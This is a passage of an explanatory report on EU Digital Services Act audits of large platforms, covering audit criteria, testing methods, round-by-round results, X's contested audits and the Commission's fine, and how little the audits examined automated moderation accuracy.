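The legal phrase "without undue delay" could mean a day or a month, so auditors need criteria to check it. The regulation requires them to base those criteria on the benchmarks the platform already uses. If a platform gives itself ten days to reply, for example, the auditor starts from ten days. According to the European Commission, an auditor who has reservations about a benchmark should still reach a positive conclusion if the platform meets it, and add a comment.

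The choice of criteria can determine an audit's result. Article 28(2) bans adverts based on profiling for users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study of four first-round audit reports, found that EY took this to mean users who state that they are under 18 when it audited Facebook and Instagram. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 would therefore count as an adult. Meta had stopped showing any adverts to users it identified as minors, so it met the criterion easily.

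There is a case for starting from the platform's benchmarks, because the law covers shops, search engines and pornography sites, and a single deadline would suit some of them badly. Solarova and colleagues, who are critical of the audits, also warn against standards too rigid for such different services. The benchmarks are also made public, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts them among the useful disclosures in the first reports. However, two platforms with the same positive conclusion may have met quite different standards, and readers have to look up the benchmarks to find out.

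The auditor also needs a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would reasonably change the conclusion. Three late replies in 10,000 probably wouldn't matter, while 3,000 would. The regulation's definition contains no percentage, so the auditor must use professional judgment to set the threshold.

### What auditors count as evidence

The first-round auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It gives general rules for planning an engagement, collecting evidence and wording a conclusion, but no method for judging moderation. DSA auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Solarova and colleagues list five techniques for collecting evidence, all taken from financial auditing. The table gives examples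 of how an auditor might apply them to Article 16(5).

| Technique | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads records, documents, code or settings | Checks that the standard reply explains how to challenge a decision |
| Observation | Watches somebody carry out a procedure | Sits beside a reviewer who is closing a report |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the process | Asks a manager what happens when a reply fails to send |
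| Confirmation | Gets corroboration from a third party | Asks an organisation that files many reports when its replies arrived |
| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Reruns the platform's own check for late replies and compares the results |

Auditors can use these techniques in two kinds of testing. In control testing, they check whether the company's safeguard works. Suppose software produces a weekly list of unanswered reports, and a manager must clear it. The auditor picks ten weeks and checks that each list exists and that somebody acted on it. If so, the auditor infers that replies generally go out.

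In substantive testing, the auditor checks results directly by sampling records, for example by drawing 60 reports at random and checking whether each received a timely and complete reply. If all 60 did, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all reports lacked such a reply. This test does not show whether the decisions explained in the replies were correct.

The regulation requires auditors to assess internal controls and carry out substantive procedures. It also calls for tests of algorithmic systems, such as independently reproducing a platform's accuracy figures.

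KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that, in the second round, auditors at most platforms varied the mix of control and substantive testing by obligation. Zalando often had controls, but its auditor never found them sufficient to support a conclusion, so it always did at least some substantive testing. No service's controls over its recommender systems, which choose what users see, were good enough for an auditor to rely on alone. More substantive testing can therefore indicate weak controls rather than a more ambitious audit.

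Both kinds of testing work best on things that stay the same. A ledger control that works in March will probably still work in May, but a platform may retrain its models or change its interface several times in between. Solarova and colleagues see this as a built-in limit of both methods and recommend adding simulated users, like the test accounts that outside researchers use.

### How one negative conclusion decides the opinion

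The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied but could improve something, such as its documentation. "Negative" means it didn't comply, even if the failure lasted only part of the year. In that case, the auditor should mention in the report that the platform complied the rest of the time. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

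The auditor then uses these conclusions to form an overall opinion on each service. Under the rule Google quotes in its response to its second audit, the opinion must be negative if the auditor reached a negative conclusion "for at least one obligation". EY had checked 352 obligations across five Google services and found that Google met 331 of them, or 94 percent. The other 21 made all five opinions negative.

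Almost any large service will fail under this rule. Suppose a service has 70 obligations and a 99 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 percent. At 94 percent per obligation, the chance is about 1 percent. Failures aren't independent, since one bad process can cause breaches of several articles, but the overall opinion is the same for a service with one small lapse as for one that breaks a quarter of the rules.

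The rule stops a platform from offsetting a failure to protect children with good results for publishing its contact details, which it could do if auditors averaged their conclusions. But "negative" covers very different failures. EY's report on the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), separates non-compliance from partial compliance and marks the partial failures that Google had already fixed, though all of these count as negative.

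### After the opinion

Under Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe unless the opinion is positive. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must justify doing so and describe any alternative measures.

A platform must publish its audit report within three months of the report's completion (EUR-Lex). X's second audit report (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The auditor adopted it on 1 September, and X's implementation report (2025) followed that month. The second round of reports came out in late November, when the earliest decisions covered by X's audit were 15 months old.

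A negative opinion carries no penalty by itself. The European Commission can use it as one of several sources when deciding whether to investigate, but it can impose a fine, of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, only through a separate decision.

### The first two rounds

KPMG compared the reports from 2024 and 2025. It sells DSA audits and audited TikTok in the first round, so it was partly reviewing its own work. This probably matters little for simple counts, which anyone can repeat from the published reports, but more for its judgment that outcomes show "steady improvement".

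| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 or 18 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

(The lower three rows refer to individual obligations.)

There are two counts of negative opinions in the first round. *From regulation to reality*, a December 2024 Compact article co-written by KPMG staff, called 18 of the 19 opinions negative. KPMG's later chart gives 84 percent, or 16 services, apparently because it counts two of the 18 as having no overall opinion. Either way, Wikipedia was the only service whose auditor found no unmet obligation.

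In the second round, the adult site Stripchat got the only fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of the points they were auditing. X's auditor faced the same difficulty and gave a negative opinion, even though it reached no negative conclusions on individual obligations. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX hadn't published reports by December 2025.

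Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of any service. Part of this change may come from how KPMG counted conclusions. Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each conclusion to every obligation in the article, so a single negative conclusion on Article 16 would count as six.

### Worse results on users' rights

The overall improvement doesn't extend to all the moderation duties. The next table gives the share of negative conclusions on seven of them.

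| Duty | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content the decision and how to challenge it, Art. 16(5) | 15% | 43% |
| Decide on reports promptly, carefully and objectively, Art. 16(6) | 36% | 14% |
| Give affected users a statement of reasons, Art. 17(1) | 26% | 5% |
| Notify the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, Art. 18(1) | 15% | 5% |
| Tell users the outcome of a complaint, Art. 20(5) | 15% | 24% |
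| Give priority to trusted flaggers, Art. 22(1) | 0% | 23% |
| Suspend people who keep filing baseless reports, Art. 23(2) | 15% | 25% |

(Trusted flaggers are organisations that national regulators have recognised for their skill at finding illegal content.)

About 21 platforms have these duties, so each one accounts for roughly 5 percentage points, and a shift from 15 to 25 percent is a change of only two or three platforms. The rise in negative conclusions on Article 16(5) is too large to dismiss that way. Nine platforms got a negative conclusion, four got a positive one with comments, and four got a positive one without comments. Auditors reached no conclusion on the other four. Newly audited services can't explain the whole rise, because only four had their first audit in 2025. Even if all four got negative conclusions, five of the older ones must have too, compared with about three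 the year before.

KPMG attributes the failures mostly to delay and poor organisation. Some platforms answered complaints late or sent standard replies without information about outside dispute bodies. Others had no technical means of recognising trusted flaggers' reports or tracking repeat offenders. These administrative failures matter to somebody who has reported a threat and hears nothing, but they aren't evidence that the platforms' decisions were wrong.

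Article 14(4) is probably the duty most directly about the quality of moderation decisions. It requires platforms to enforce their own rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Every service passed, but KPMG reports that for this duty the services relied mostly on processes and controls covered in other articles, which are indirect evidence of how they treat actual posts. In HateAid's test, which covered much of the same period, platforms removed fewer than half of the reported posts.

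### Did compliance improve, or only the scores?

Some of the improvement is probably real. Platforms had a year between rounds to act on a list of recommendations, and some of the clearest gains were on duties that a company can largely meet with a one-time fix. The share of negative conclusions on recommender systems, where the duties are mainly to publish an explanation and offer an option without profiling, fell from between 13 and 25 percent to zero. Results got worse on several duties that require a timely response in each case. If auditors had become more lenient, results would more likely have improved on all duties. However, KPMG found little evidence so far that the platforms' quick fixes to their reporting procedures will last.

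The choice of auditor also affects the scores. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI Consulting criticised X in the first round even on points that the Commission was already investigating, and X then replaced it with BDO. BDO reached no negative conclusions on X's individual obligations. X may have fixed its problems, but in December 2025 the Commission fined it partly because its public archive of adverts lacked essential data and was hard to access. BDO may have declined to judge that duty, or examined a later period than the Commission did, but whatever the reason, the absence of negative conclusions was poor evidence that X complied.

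Auditors can also test the same rule in very different ways. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users change how a recommender system works for them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, but on Facebook and Instagram it checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG reported that it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones despite similar gaps. A platform's score could therefore rise because its auditor became less candid. KPMG can't rule this out for the second round, because many reports didn't consistently disclose how the auditor had tested each obligation.

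A third possible explanation is that auditors judged fewer obligations, but this probably accounts for little of the overall gain. KPMG's percentages for each round exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. In the second round, these made up about 4 percent, based on an average of the results KPMG charts for the 23 services. Including them lowers the positive share from 79 to about 76 percent, still above the first round's 72 percent, which also excludes undecided obligations.

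Missing conclusions matter more for particular duties. On Article 16(6), which requires careful handling of reports, negative conclusions fell from 36 to 14 percent, but auditors reached no conclusion for another four platforms (19 percent). If all four had failed, the negative share would have been 33 percent, eliminating most of the improvement.

A fairer comparison would follow the same 19 services through both rounds, include only the obligations that an auditor judged both times, and note every change of auditor or benchmark. The material for most of this is already public.

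### The third round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveyed the audits and the platforms' own risk assessments on 1 December 2026, when the third round was still incomplete. The clearest audit result it reports is that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting rejected that argument, but only the Commission or a court can make the company act on the finding.

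Auditors had more to judge this time, which will complicate comparisons with 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the additions, including a code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it and the detailed rules on researchers' access to data. The Commission has also issued guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure themselves against these. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a standard that the platforms didn't write. For instance, they don't accept a user's stated age as sufficient, so an auditor would find it harder to defend EY's reading of "reasonable certainty" for Meta.

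In August 2026 the Commission extended the audit requirement to ChatGPT, as a search engine, and to Roblox and Reddit, as platforms (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They have until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The first audited period starts then. The auditor has up to a year to finish the report, and publication can take another three months, so the first compulsory audit of ChatGPT may not be public until early 2028.

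## How closely have the EU audits examined the automated systems?

The published reports suggest that the EU audits have not examined the automated systems very closely. An auditor can check every duty in the DSA without finding out how often a classifier is wrong. The most relevant duty is in Article 15(1)(e), which requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Auditors have the legal access to check these figures against actual decisions, and the audit regulation mentions reproducing them as a possible test. In three audits of X and YouTube, the auditors took an easier approach instead.

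### Three audits of the same duty

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* of X and EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) come from the first round. The accounting firm BDO carried out the third audit, which X published in 2025.

| Audit | Conclusion on Article 15(1) | What the auditor checked about accuracy and error |
|---|---|---|
| FTI Consulting, X, 2024 | Negative | Whether X's report contained error rates (it didn't) |
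| EY, YouTube, 2024 | Positive | Whether published figures matched Google's data, and whether Google monitored a moderation system |
| BDO, X, 2025 | Positive | Nothing in the eleven published procedures |

BDO quoted the whole obligation, including the words about accuracy and error, and then listed eleven procedures. It questioned someone at X for the first, and for the other ten it checked X's public website, or the transparency report there, for items such as the number of government orders. Anyone could repeat those ten, and none of them deals with accuracy or error rates. Two concern automation, but they cover other parts of Article 15(1), namely the number of notices X processed by automated means and general information about its automated tools.

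X may have published the required indicators by then. Its first report in the EU's common template, for the second half of 2025, did give accuracy, precision and recall. But BDO's positive conclusion is hardly evidence either way, because nothing in the public version shows that BDO looked. (On Article 14(1), BDO recorded a positive conclusion beside a sentence stating that X "partially complied".)

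FTI Consulting had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, mainly by reading X's report. It found that the report gave no error rates or safeguards for X's automated moderation and didn't break down users' complaints by reason. FTI also interviewed X's specialists and watched a live demonstration of how they compiled the data, which they did by hand whenever X needed figures. FTI didn't test how often the software was right.

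FTI criticised the absence of error rates but left them out of its recommendation, which was that X describe its automated tools, their purposes and the safeguards. In its *Audit Implementation Report*, X promised to add details of the tools and safeguards by the end of 2024, but did not mention error rates either. X could therefore have followed the recommendation fully and still breached the obligation, and BDO's procedures would not have detected the breach.

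EY did much more work on YouTube. It checked that Google had extracted the figures correctly from its source data into an internal dashboard, and compared the dashboard with the published report. It also checked that suitable staff had reviewed the report. EY treated an error of more than 5 percent as material, while BDO set no materiality threshold for this duty. These checks gave EY a good chance of noticing if Google had extracted or copied a figure wrongly.

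EY picked one automated content moderation system, read its documentation and dashboards, and established that Google monitored its performance throughout the period. EY found that performance hadn't changed significantly, judged against predefined thresholds, and that there was a formal process for investigating anomalies. It didn't report how well the system performed, and a classifier that was wrong a third of the time all year would also show no significant change.

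Comparing a report with the dashboard can miss implausible figures. YouTube later reported a recall of 0.15 percent for user content, and if the dashboard contained the same number, an auditor would find that the two matched.

A direct test of precision wouldn't take much work. The auditor could draw 300 automated removals at random and have two trained people label each one under YouTube's policy, without seeing the original decision. If the true precision were 90 percent, the estimate would usually fall within 3.4 percentage points of it. At two minutes per label, the work would take 20 hours. Doing it in all 24 official EU languages would take 480 hours, or about three months for one person. Measuring recall would take far more work, but an auditor could at least ask how the company had measured it.

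Anyone extending the comparison to other platforms faces hundreds of pages per audit. Scott and Jahangir describe a public library of DSA reports, built by Tech Policy Press, that lets an AI assistant search the audits and return passages with page references to the originals.

### EY's disclaimer on algorithms

In its YouTube audit, EY examined only some of the platform's algorithmic systems, and only certain aspects of those. It warned that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely enough, and that they may reproduce their programmers' biases. EY therefore gave no assurance about how Google designs, runs and monitors these systems. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contain similar statements, according to Daniel Holznagel, who reviewed most of the first-round reports for the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam.

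Holznagel calls the statement a white flag. If algorithms may not work as intended, he argues, that is a reason to test them.

This is a little harsh. EY used much the same wording about YouTube's internal controls, which it tested at length without giving an opinion on their overall effectiveness. The disclaimer therefore doesn't mean that EY ignored algorithms. It inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender systems and compared them with what YouTube tells the public. But because of the disclaimer, readers can't cite EY's positive conclusion on Article 15(1) as evidence that YouTube's classifiers work, which is how most would want to use the audit. The conclusion even rests partly on Google's monitoring of a moderation system, and EY gives no assurance on monitoring.

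The regulation partly excuses the auditors, because it requires them to test algorithmic systems only where they still have reasonable doubts. Holznagel, whose main concern is recommender systems, replies that this is a minimum, and that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have supplied plenty of reasons for doubt. Outside tests of classifiers give further reasons, such as the finding that some services flagged harmless sentences because the sentences named a minority. An auditor who had read those studies would find it hard not to doubt accuracy figures that a platform calculated for itself.

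### The platform's reading of the law

An auditor has to decide what the law requires before testing anything. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed to give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found that for Facebook, EY copied the text of each article as its criteria and added Meta's own definition where Meta had one. He found no place where EY interpreted the DSA for itself or called Meta's reading inadequate.

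Some of these definitions are generous to the platform. Article 23(1) requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. A stricter auditor might have asked whether this block meets the law's requirement to suspend users "for a reasonable period of time".

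Article 14(4) requires X to enforce its rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner. In its audit of X, BDO defined this as "Performed in accordance with X's policies," so X could hardly fail unless it broke its own rules. BDO then read X's published policies and asked somebody at X whether the company met the standard. It reached a positive conclusion but did not describe checking any moderation decisions.

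FTI Consulting had looked at the same duty in 2024 and found that X treated some accounts differently, including those with more than 25,000 followers and those with gold or grey badges. It also found that X did little automatic detection of rule-breaking posts. FTI still passed X, with comments, and recommended consistent enforcement for all accounts. X declined, arguing that posts from large accounts spread further and so need faster attention, and that more experienced analysts review complaints about these accounts under the same policies. This is a reasonable defence of giving large accounts priority, but it is less convincing for the exemptions that FTI also reported. BDO does not mention any of this in describing its work on Article 14(4).

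Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA, not with a platform's version of it. He reads the regulation's reference to the platform's benchmarks as being about measurement, not the legal standard, but admits that the wording is ambiguous. The Commission's guidance also seems to contradict him, since it allows a platform to pass an audit on its own benchmark, with a comment if the auditor has reservations. If so, the Commission is partly at fault. But even under that guidance, an auditor could have commented on a definition as circular as the one for Article 14(4).

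Auditors can assess a platform against criteria it didn't write. FTI Consulting applied eight standard readability measures to judge whether X's terms were clear, and concluded from one of the measures that a 12- or 13-year-old could be expected to understand them. Readability formulas are crude, but anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

### One receipt, millions of decisions

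Holznagel complains that the auditors did so little testing. For example, when somebody reports illegal content, the platform must confirm that it received the report. EY checked this on Facebook by inspecting one submission. It did much the same on YouTube, where it also inspected the system's settings and the controls over changes to them.

Checking one example is sensible for an automatic receipt. If the software sends the same reply to every report and nobody can change it without approval, a second example adds little. But a classifier may be right about one post and wrong about the next with the same settings. If it makes the right decision 80 percent of the time, an auditor who checks one post has an 80 percent chance of finding no error. With 30 posts, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

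Records can also be too thin to support an auditor's conclusion. YouTube must tell people what it decided about their reports, and EY assessed this duty against YouTube's own limit of five days after the decision. EY reached a positive conclusion with comments, but recommended that YouTube keep evidence of when it makes each decision. If that date was sometimes missing, it is unclear how EY could tell whether YouTube had sent the notice within five days.

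Large live tests are possible. Holznagel points to an evaluation of NetzDG, Germany's earlier law on illegal content, in which the evaluators sent platforms a substantial number of reports and watched how the platforms responded. HateAid's test of 301 posts worked the same way, and an auditor with access to the platform's records could also look up why each report failed.

In a study published at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, Solarova and colleagues propose a different kind of live test, in which auditors run automated accounts that behave like particular kinds of users, then record and compare how the platform's algorithms respond. To check the ban on adverts based on profiling minors, for example, an auditor could create one set of accounts that claim to be 20 but follow people and watch content typical of 14-year-olds, and another set that behaves like adults, then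 see whether the adverts differ. If the first set got adverts for school bags and teenage games, the platform would evidently have inferred something about their age.

An auditor could test moderation the same way, by submitting pairs of posts that differ in one word, as outside researchers have done. Unlike Shukla and colleagues on Twitch, a DSA auditor can ask to use the platform's test environment, where the public doesn't see the posts and nobody bans the accounts.

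Auditors would still need to sample real decisions as well as using simulated users, because invented posts don't give the error rate on real ones. A test environment may also run an older model than the live site, so the auditor would have to check which version it was testing and confirm at least some results on the public service.

### X's first audit

X's two auditors disagreed about much more than transparency reports. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. FTI audited X from March to August 2024 and gave conclusions even on duties that the Commission was investigating.

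Two of the negative conclusions concerned systemic risk. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. John Albert, also writing for the DSA Observatory, found that X was the only one of the 19 services in the first round to receive a negative conclusion on either article. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but didn't produce it. FTI also objected to how X had assessed "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up can also create risk.

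FTI Consulting recommended a full assessment of each recommender system, with measures of how well it works and continuous monitoring. It also concluded that X had no measurements of whether its safeguards were effective. This kind of scrutiny is useful for automated systems but rare in the first-round audits. Most auditors checked that a platform had a documented procedure for assessing risks, but not whether the platform had identified the right risks.

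FTI was harsher than the accounting firms, but it wasn't always more thorough. It defined reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", which sounds looser than the regulation's high level of confidence. It followed the standards of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, while the accounting firms used ISAE 3000. It cut back its planned testing of X's reporting tool because time was limited and X was short of staff, and it acknowledged that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence in some areas. It couldn't gather enough evidence to conclude whether X handles reports of illegal content promptly, carefully and objectively.

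X accepted some of the recommendations and had already fixed faults in its contact pages by the time it replied. It refused to follow the recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the articles require, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Because X gave reasons, the refusal was not in itself a breach.

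### A new auditor and ten undecided provisions

X then hired BDO for the second round. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO counted 75 requirements that applied to X, and they fall into three groups:

- On 51, it reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments.
- On 14, X reported that no relevant case had occurred, so BDO assessed only the design of its procedures.
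- On ten, it reached no conclusion because the Commission was investigating.

The 14 include, surprisingly, Article 23(1), on suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X's management confirmed that there had been no occurrence between August 2024 and June 2025, which would mean that none of its tens of millions of EU users met the condition in ten months. FTI had found suspensions under the same article a year earlier, though X's report specified only those for copyright and similar violations. How X defined an occurrence may explain this.

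The ten undecided provisions included the systemic risk duties and two duties that directly concern moderation. X must tell people what it decided about their reports, and it must handle those reports promptly, carefully and objectively. FTI had already failed to reach a conclusion on the second duty, so after two compulsory audits no auditor had established whether X handles reports of illegal content properly. The best public evidence for the period is still HateAid's small test, in which X removed about 74 percent of the reported posts that were very probably illegal.

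BDO said it would have given X a positive opinion with comments if the ten provisions hadn't been under investigation. It called the opinion negative because it couldn't test them, although that is a reason for a disclaimer of opinion, not a negative opinion.

After X replaced FTI with BDO, its audit no longer contained critical findings on systemic risk. Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold judgment. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that had advised its members to do so. The order of events fits that suspicion, but X may have had ordinary reasons, such as price or a wish to work with an accounting firm. Some EU rules on other kinds of audits require companies to change auditors periodically.

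### The fine, and what the Commission tested

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X €120 million for misleading users with its "verified" checkmark, keeping an inadequate public archive of adverts, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. BDO had found no breaches of X's individual duties, but it had reached no conclusion on the provisions involved here, so its findings didn't contradict the Commission's. The decision did not settle whether X had met its systemic risk duties.

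FTI Consulting's audit of X contradicted the European Commission on one point. In August 2024, FTI concluded that X complied with the duty to keep an archive of adverts and that the archive contained the required information, though FTI found the search tool impractical. The Commission had sent X preliminary findings of a breach six weeks earlier. X later relied on the audit's conclusions in its defence. The Commission rejected the argument and quoted FTI's criticism that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user" as evidence against X.

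The Commission also had evidence of a kind that auditors seldom collect. A researcher at ISC-PIF, a French complex systems institute, had records of 31,362 adverts that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The researcher searched X's archive for adverts placed by 20 large advertisers. One advertiser was missing altogether, and the archive returned only 5,768 of the 11,045 adverts from the other 19, or 52 percent. In a random sample of 250 adverts from the whole set, it returned 58 percent. X pointed to other studies that it said confirmed the archive's accuracy, but the Commission gave them less weight because of their methods and smaller samples.

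The Commission's staff tested the archive too. X made users wait 200 seconds for a search result, a delay the Commission describes as intentional. When the staff bypassed it, they got accurate results in 15 seconds.

These tests concern adverts, but an audit of moderation could also start from what real users experienced and check whether the company's record contains it. FTI worked largely from documents, interviews and public information, and it passed an archive that lacked over 40 percent of the adverts in both samples.

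### Should auditors wait for the Commission?

BDO was following common practice. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on their systemic risk duties because of open investigations. KPMG left out six provisions for TikTok. EY left out 14 for Facebook, including many of the main ones on moderation, such as those on handling reports, giving users reasons for moderation decisions and dealing with complaints.

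The auditors' position has some merit. According to Albert, the European Contact Group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert adds fear of liability as an unstated reason. If an auditor passes a platform that the Commission later fines, the auditor may face legal or professional trouble. The systemic risk duties are also new and broad, with no settled benchmarks, so two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. FTI's experience with the advert archive shows that conflict with the Commission is a real possibility.

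Holznagel thinks that the law doesn't allow the omissions. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and he rejects three possible justifications:

- *Confidential information.* The platform may black out sensitive passages in the public version, so confidentiality is no reason to skip the work.
- *Lack of cooperation.* An auditor could fairly give up if the platform withheld evidence, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully.
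- *Self-incrimination.* Companies have only limited protection against incriminating themselves, and the auditors didn't invoke it.

The rules do let an auditor leave a point undecided if it explains why it couldn't reach reasonable assurance, so the dispute is about whether an open investigation prevents the auditor from reaching it. On most of the ten provisions, it is hard to see why it would, since the auditor still has the right to access X's data, staff and test systems. Reasonable assurance has never required an auditor to rule out the possibility of unseen evidence, in a regulator's files or anywhere else.

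The argument about the Commission's evidence is also weaker for some duties than for others. BDO wrote that it hadn't obtained enough documentation of the reasons and criteria behind the proceedings against X. But X had received the Commission's preliminary findings on the checkmark, the advert archive and researcher access in July 2024, more than a year before BDO finished. Unless confidentiality rules prevented this, BDO could have asked X for the findings. BDO's difficulty was greater for systemic risk, because the Commission had made no such findings on it in this case.

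Fear of liability explains the auditors' caution but doesn't fully justify it. BDO's report already states that the firm accepts no responsibility to anyone but X, although that wouldn't protect its reputation or stop a regulator from questioning its competence. The auditors also left out the areas where an independent check would be most useful. If an investigation and any appeals take five years, the public could go that long without an audit of the duties that worried the Commission most. By December 2025, the Commission hadn't formally said whether it accepts these omissions.

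An auditor could reduce the risk and still do the work by taking a sample of reports and publishing how long X took to decide on each and how many of the decisions independent lawyers disagreed with. The Commission would then decide whether the results amount to a breach, and the auditor would have to defend only its measurements. This would fall short of the conclusion that Article 37 requires, but it would be far more useful than reporting no results.

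### After the fine

A May notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) summarises a court action against the decision that imposed the fine. The applicant argues, among other things, that the Commission failed to show that Elon Musk and the companies involved form a single economic entity, and that it violated the applicant's rights of defence. The United States has announced that it will support Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

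The Commission's wider investigation of X was still open that month. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman had found the Commission guilty of maladministration for refusing, on general grounds, to release X's risk assessment report. The Commission had argued that publication could undermine the investigation, but the Ombudsman thought it should have assessed the document individually.

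In July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct two of the three breaches, which concerned adverts and researcher access. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X's main commitments are to improve the archive's search tool and speed, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop forbidding them to scrape it. An outside auditor must then examine the changes, and X must carry out all of the auditor's recommendations. X has no such duty after its yearly audit, so it was able to reject FTI's recommendations on systemic risk.

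The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had called X's plan insufficient because its audit measures were insufficient. The European Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until about mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit the audit.

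## Which standards and tools can a company adopt?

A DSA auditor often has to judge a platform by benchmarks that the platform wrote. Companies that want an external benchmark can choose from several, and some are free. The Safe Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation works. Britain's accreditation scheme and audits of child-abuse image databases examine a product, while the Media Rating Council examines published figures. Using open-source moderation software doesn't bring certification, but it can make a later audit much easier. None of these options sets a minimum recall, so a system could miss most violations in one language and still do well on several of them.

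### The Safe Framework

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an association of technology companies that includes Google and Meta, wrote the Safe Framework as a common way to describe and assess moderation work. In June 2025, ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, adopted it as ISO/IEC 25389 through a procedure for turning existing specifications into international standards. The industry it applies to therefore largely wrote the standard. ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025) is 26 pages long and free.

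The standard contains five commitments: a company should consider possible abuse while developing a product, adopt rules and make somebody responsible for them, enforce the rules, improve its methods as risks change, and be open about what it does. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership's *DTSP Best Practices Framework* presents all five as necessary, but each company can choose how to fulfill them.

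An assessment starts with choosing which products to cover. The assessor then chooses one of three levels of depth based on the organisation's size and the product's impact, so a small forum gets a lighter review than a large social network. The review has five steps: discover, identify, assess, test and report.

One practice in the framework is to develop methods for evaluating whether policies and operations are accurate. Suppose a video site has a team that relabels 500 removed videos every week. An assessment of that practice might go like this:

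| Step | What the assessor might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Find out how the site checks its decisions | Written procedure, interviews with the team |
| Identify | Work out what could go wrong and which safeguard addresses it | List of risks, description of the weekly relabelling |
| Assess | Judge whether the safeguard is well designed | Sampling method, instructions to labellers |
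| Test | Pick several weeks and check that the work took place | The labels, the error rates, records of what managers did about them |
| Report | Rate the practice and recommend improvements | A summary for the site's management |

The framework rates maturity on five levels: ad hoc, repeatable, defined, managed and optimized. Occasional checks by one employee would be ad hoc. A written weekly routine would probably count as defined, and the site could climb higher by tracking the results and acting on them. It could do so even if a third of its removals were wrong, because the scale measures the practice, not the error rate. The routine also can't measure recall, because the 500 removed videos include none that the site wrongly left up. A good assessor would ask for a sample of the videos left up, but the standard lets the company choose its method.

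ISO/IEC 25389 consists of recommendations, so a company cannot fail it in the ordinary sense. It is for internal use and does not cover public reporting. ISO/IEC also states that the standard is not a management system standard, the type companies usually seek certificates for. A company can therefore say that it follows the standard without publishing anything or letting an outsider check the claim.

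DTSP's first report on its members' self-assessments had the same weakness. Tech Policy Press's *Tech firms take first step toward self regulation on trust safety* welcomed the report but objected that it offered little insight into individual companies and no way to check the findings. DTSP had promised third-party assessments as the next step.

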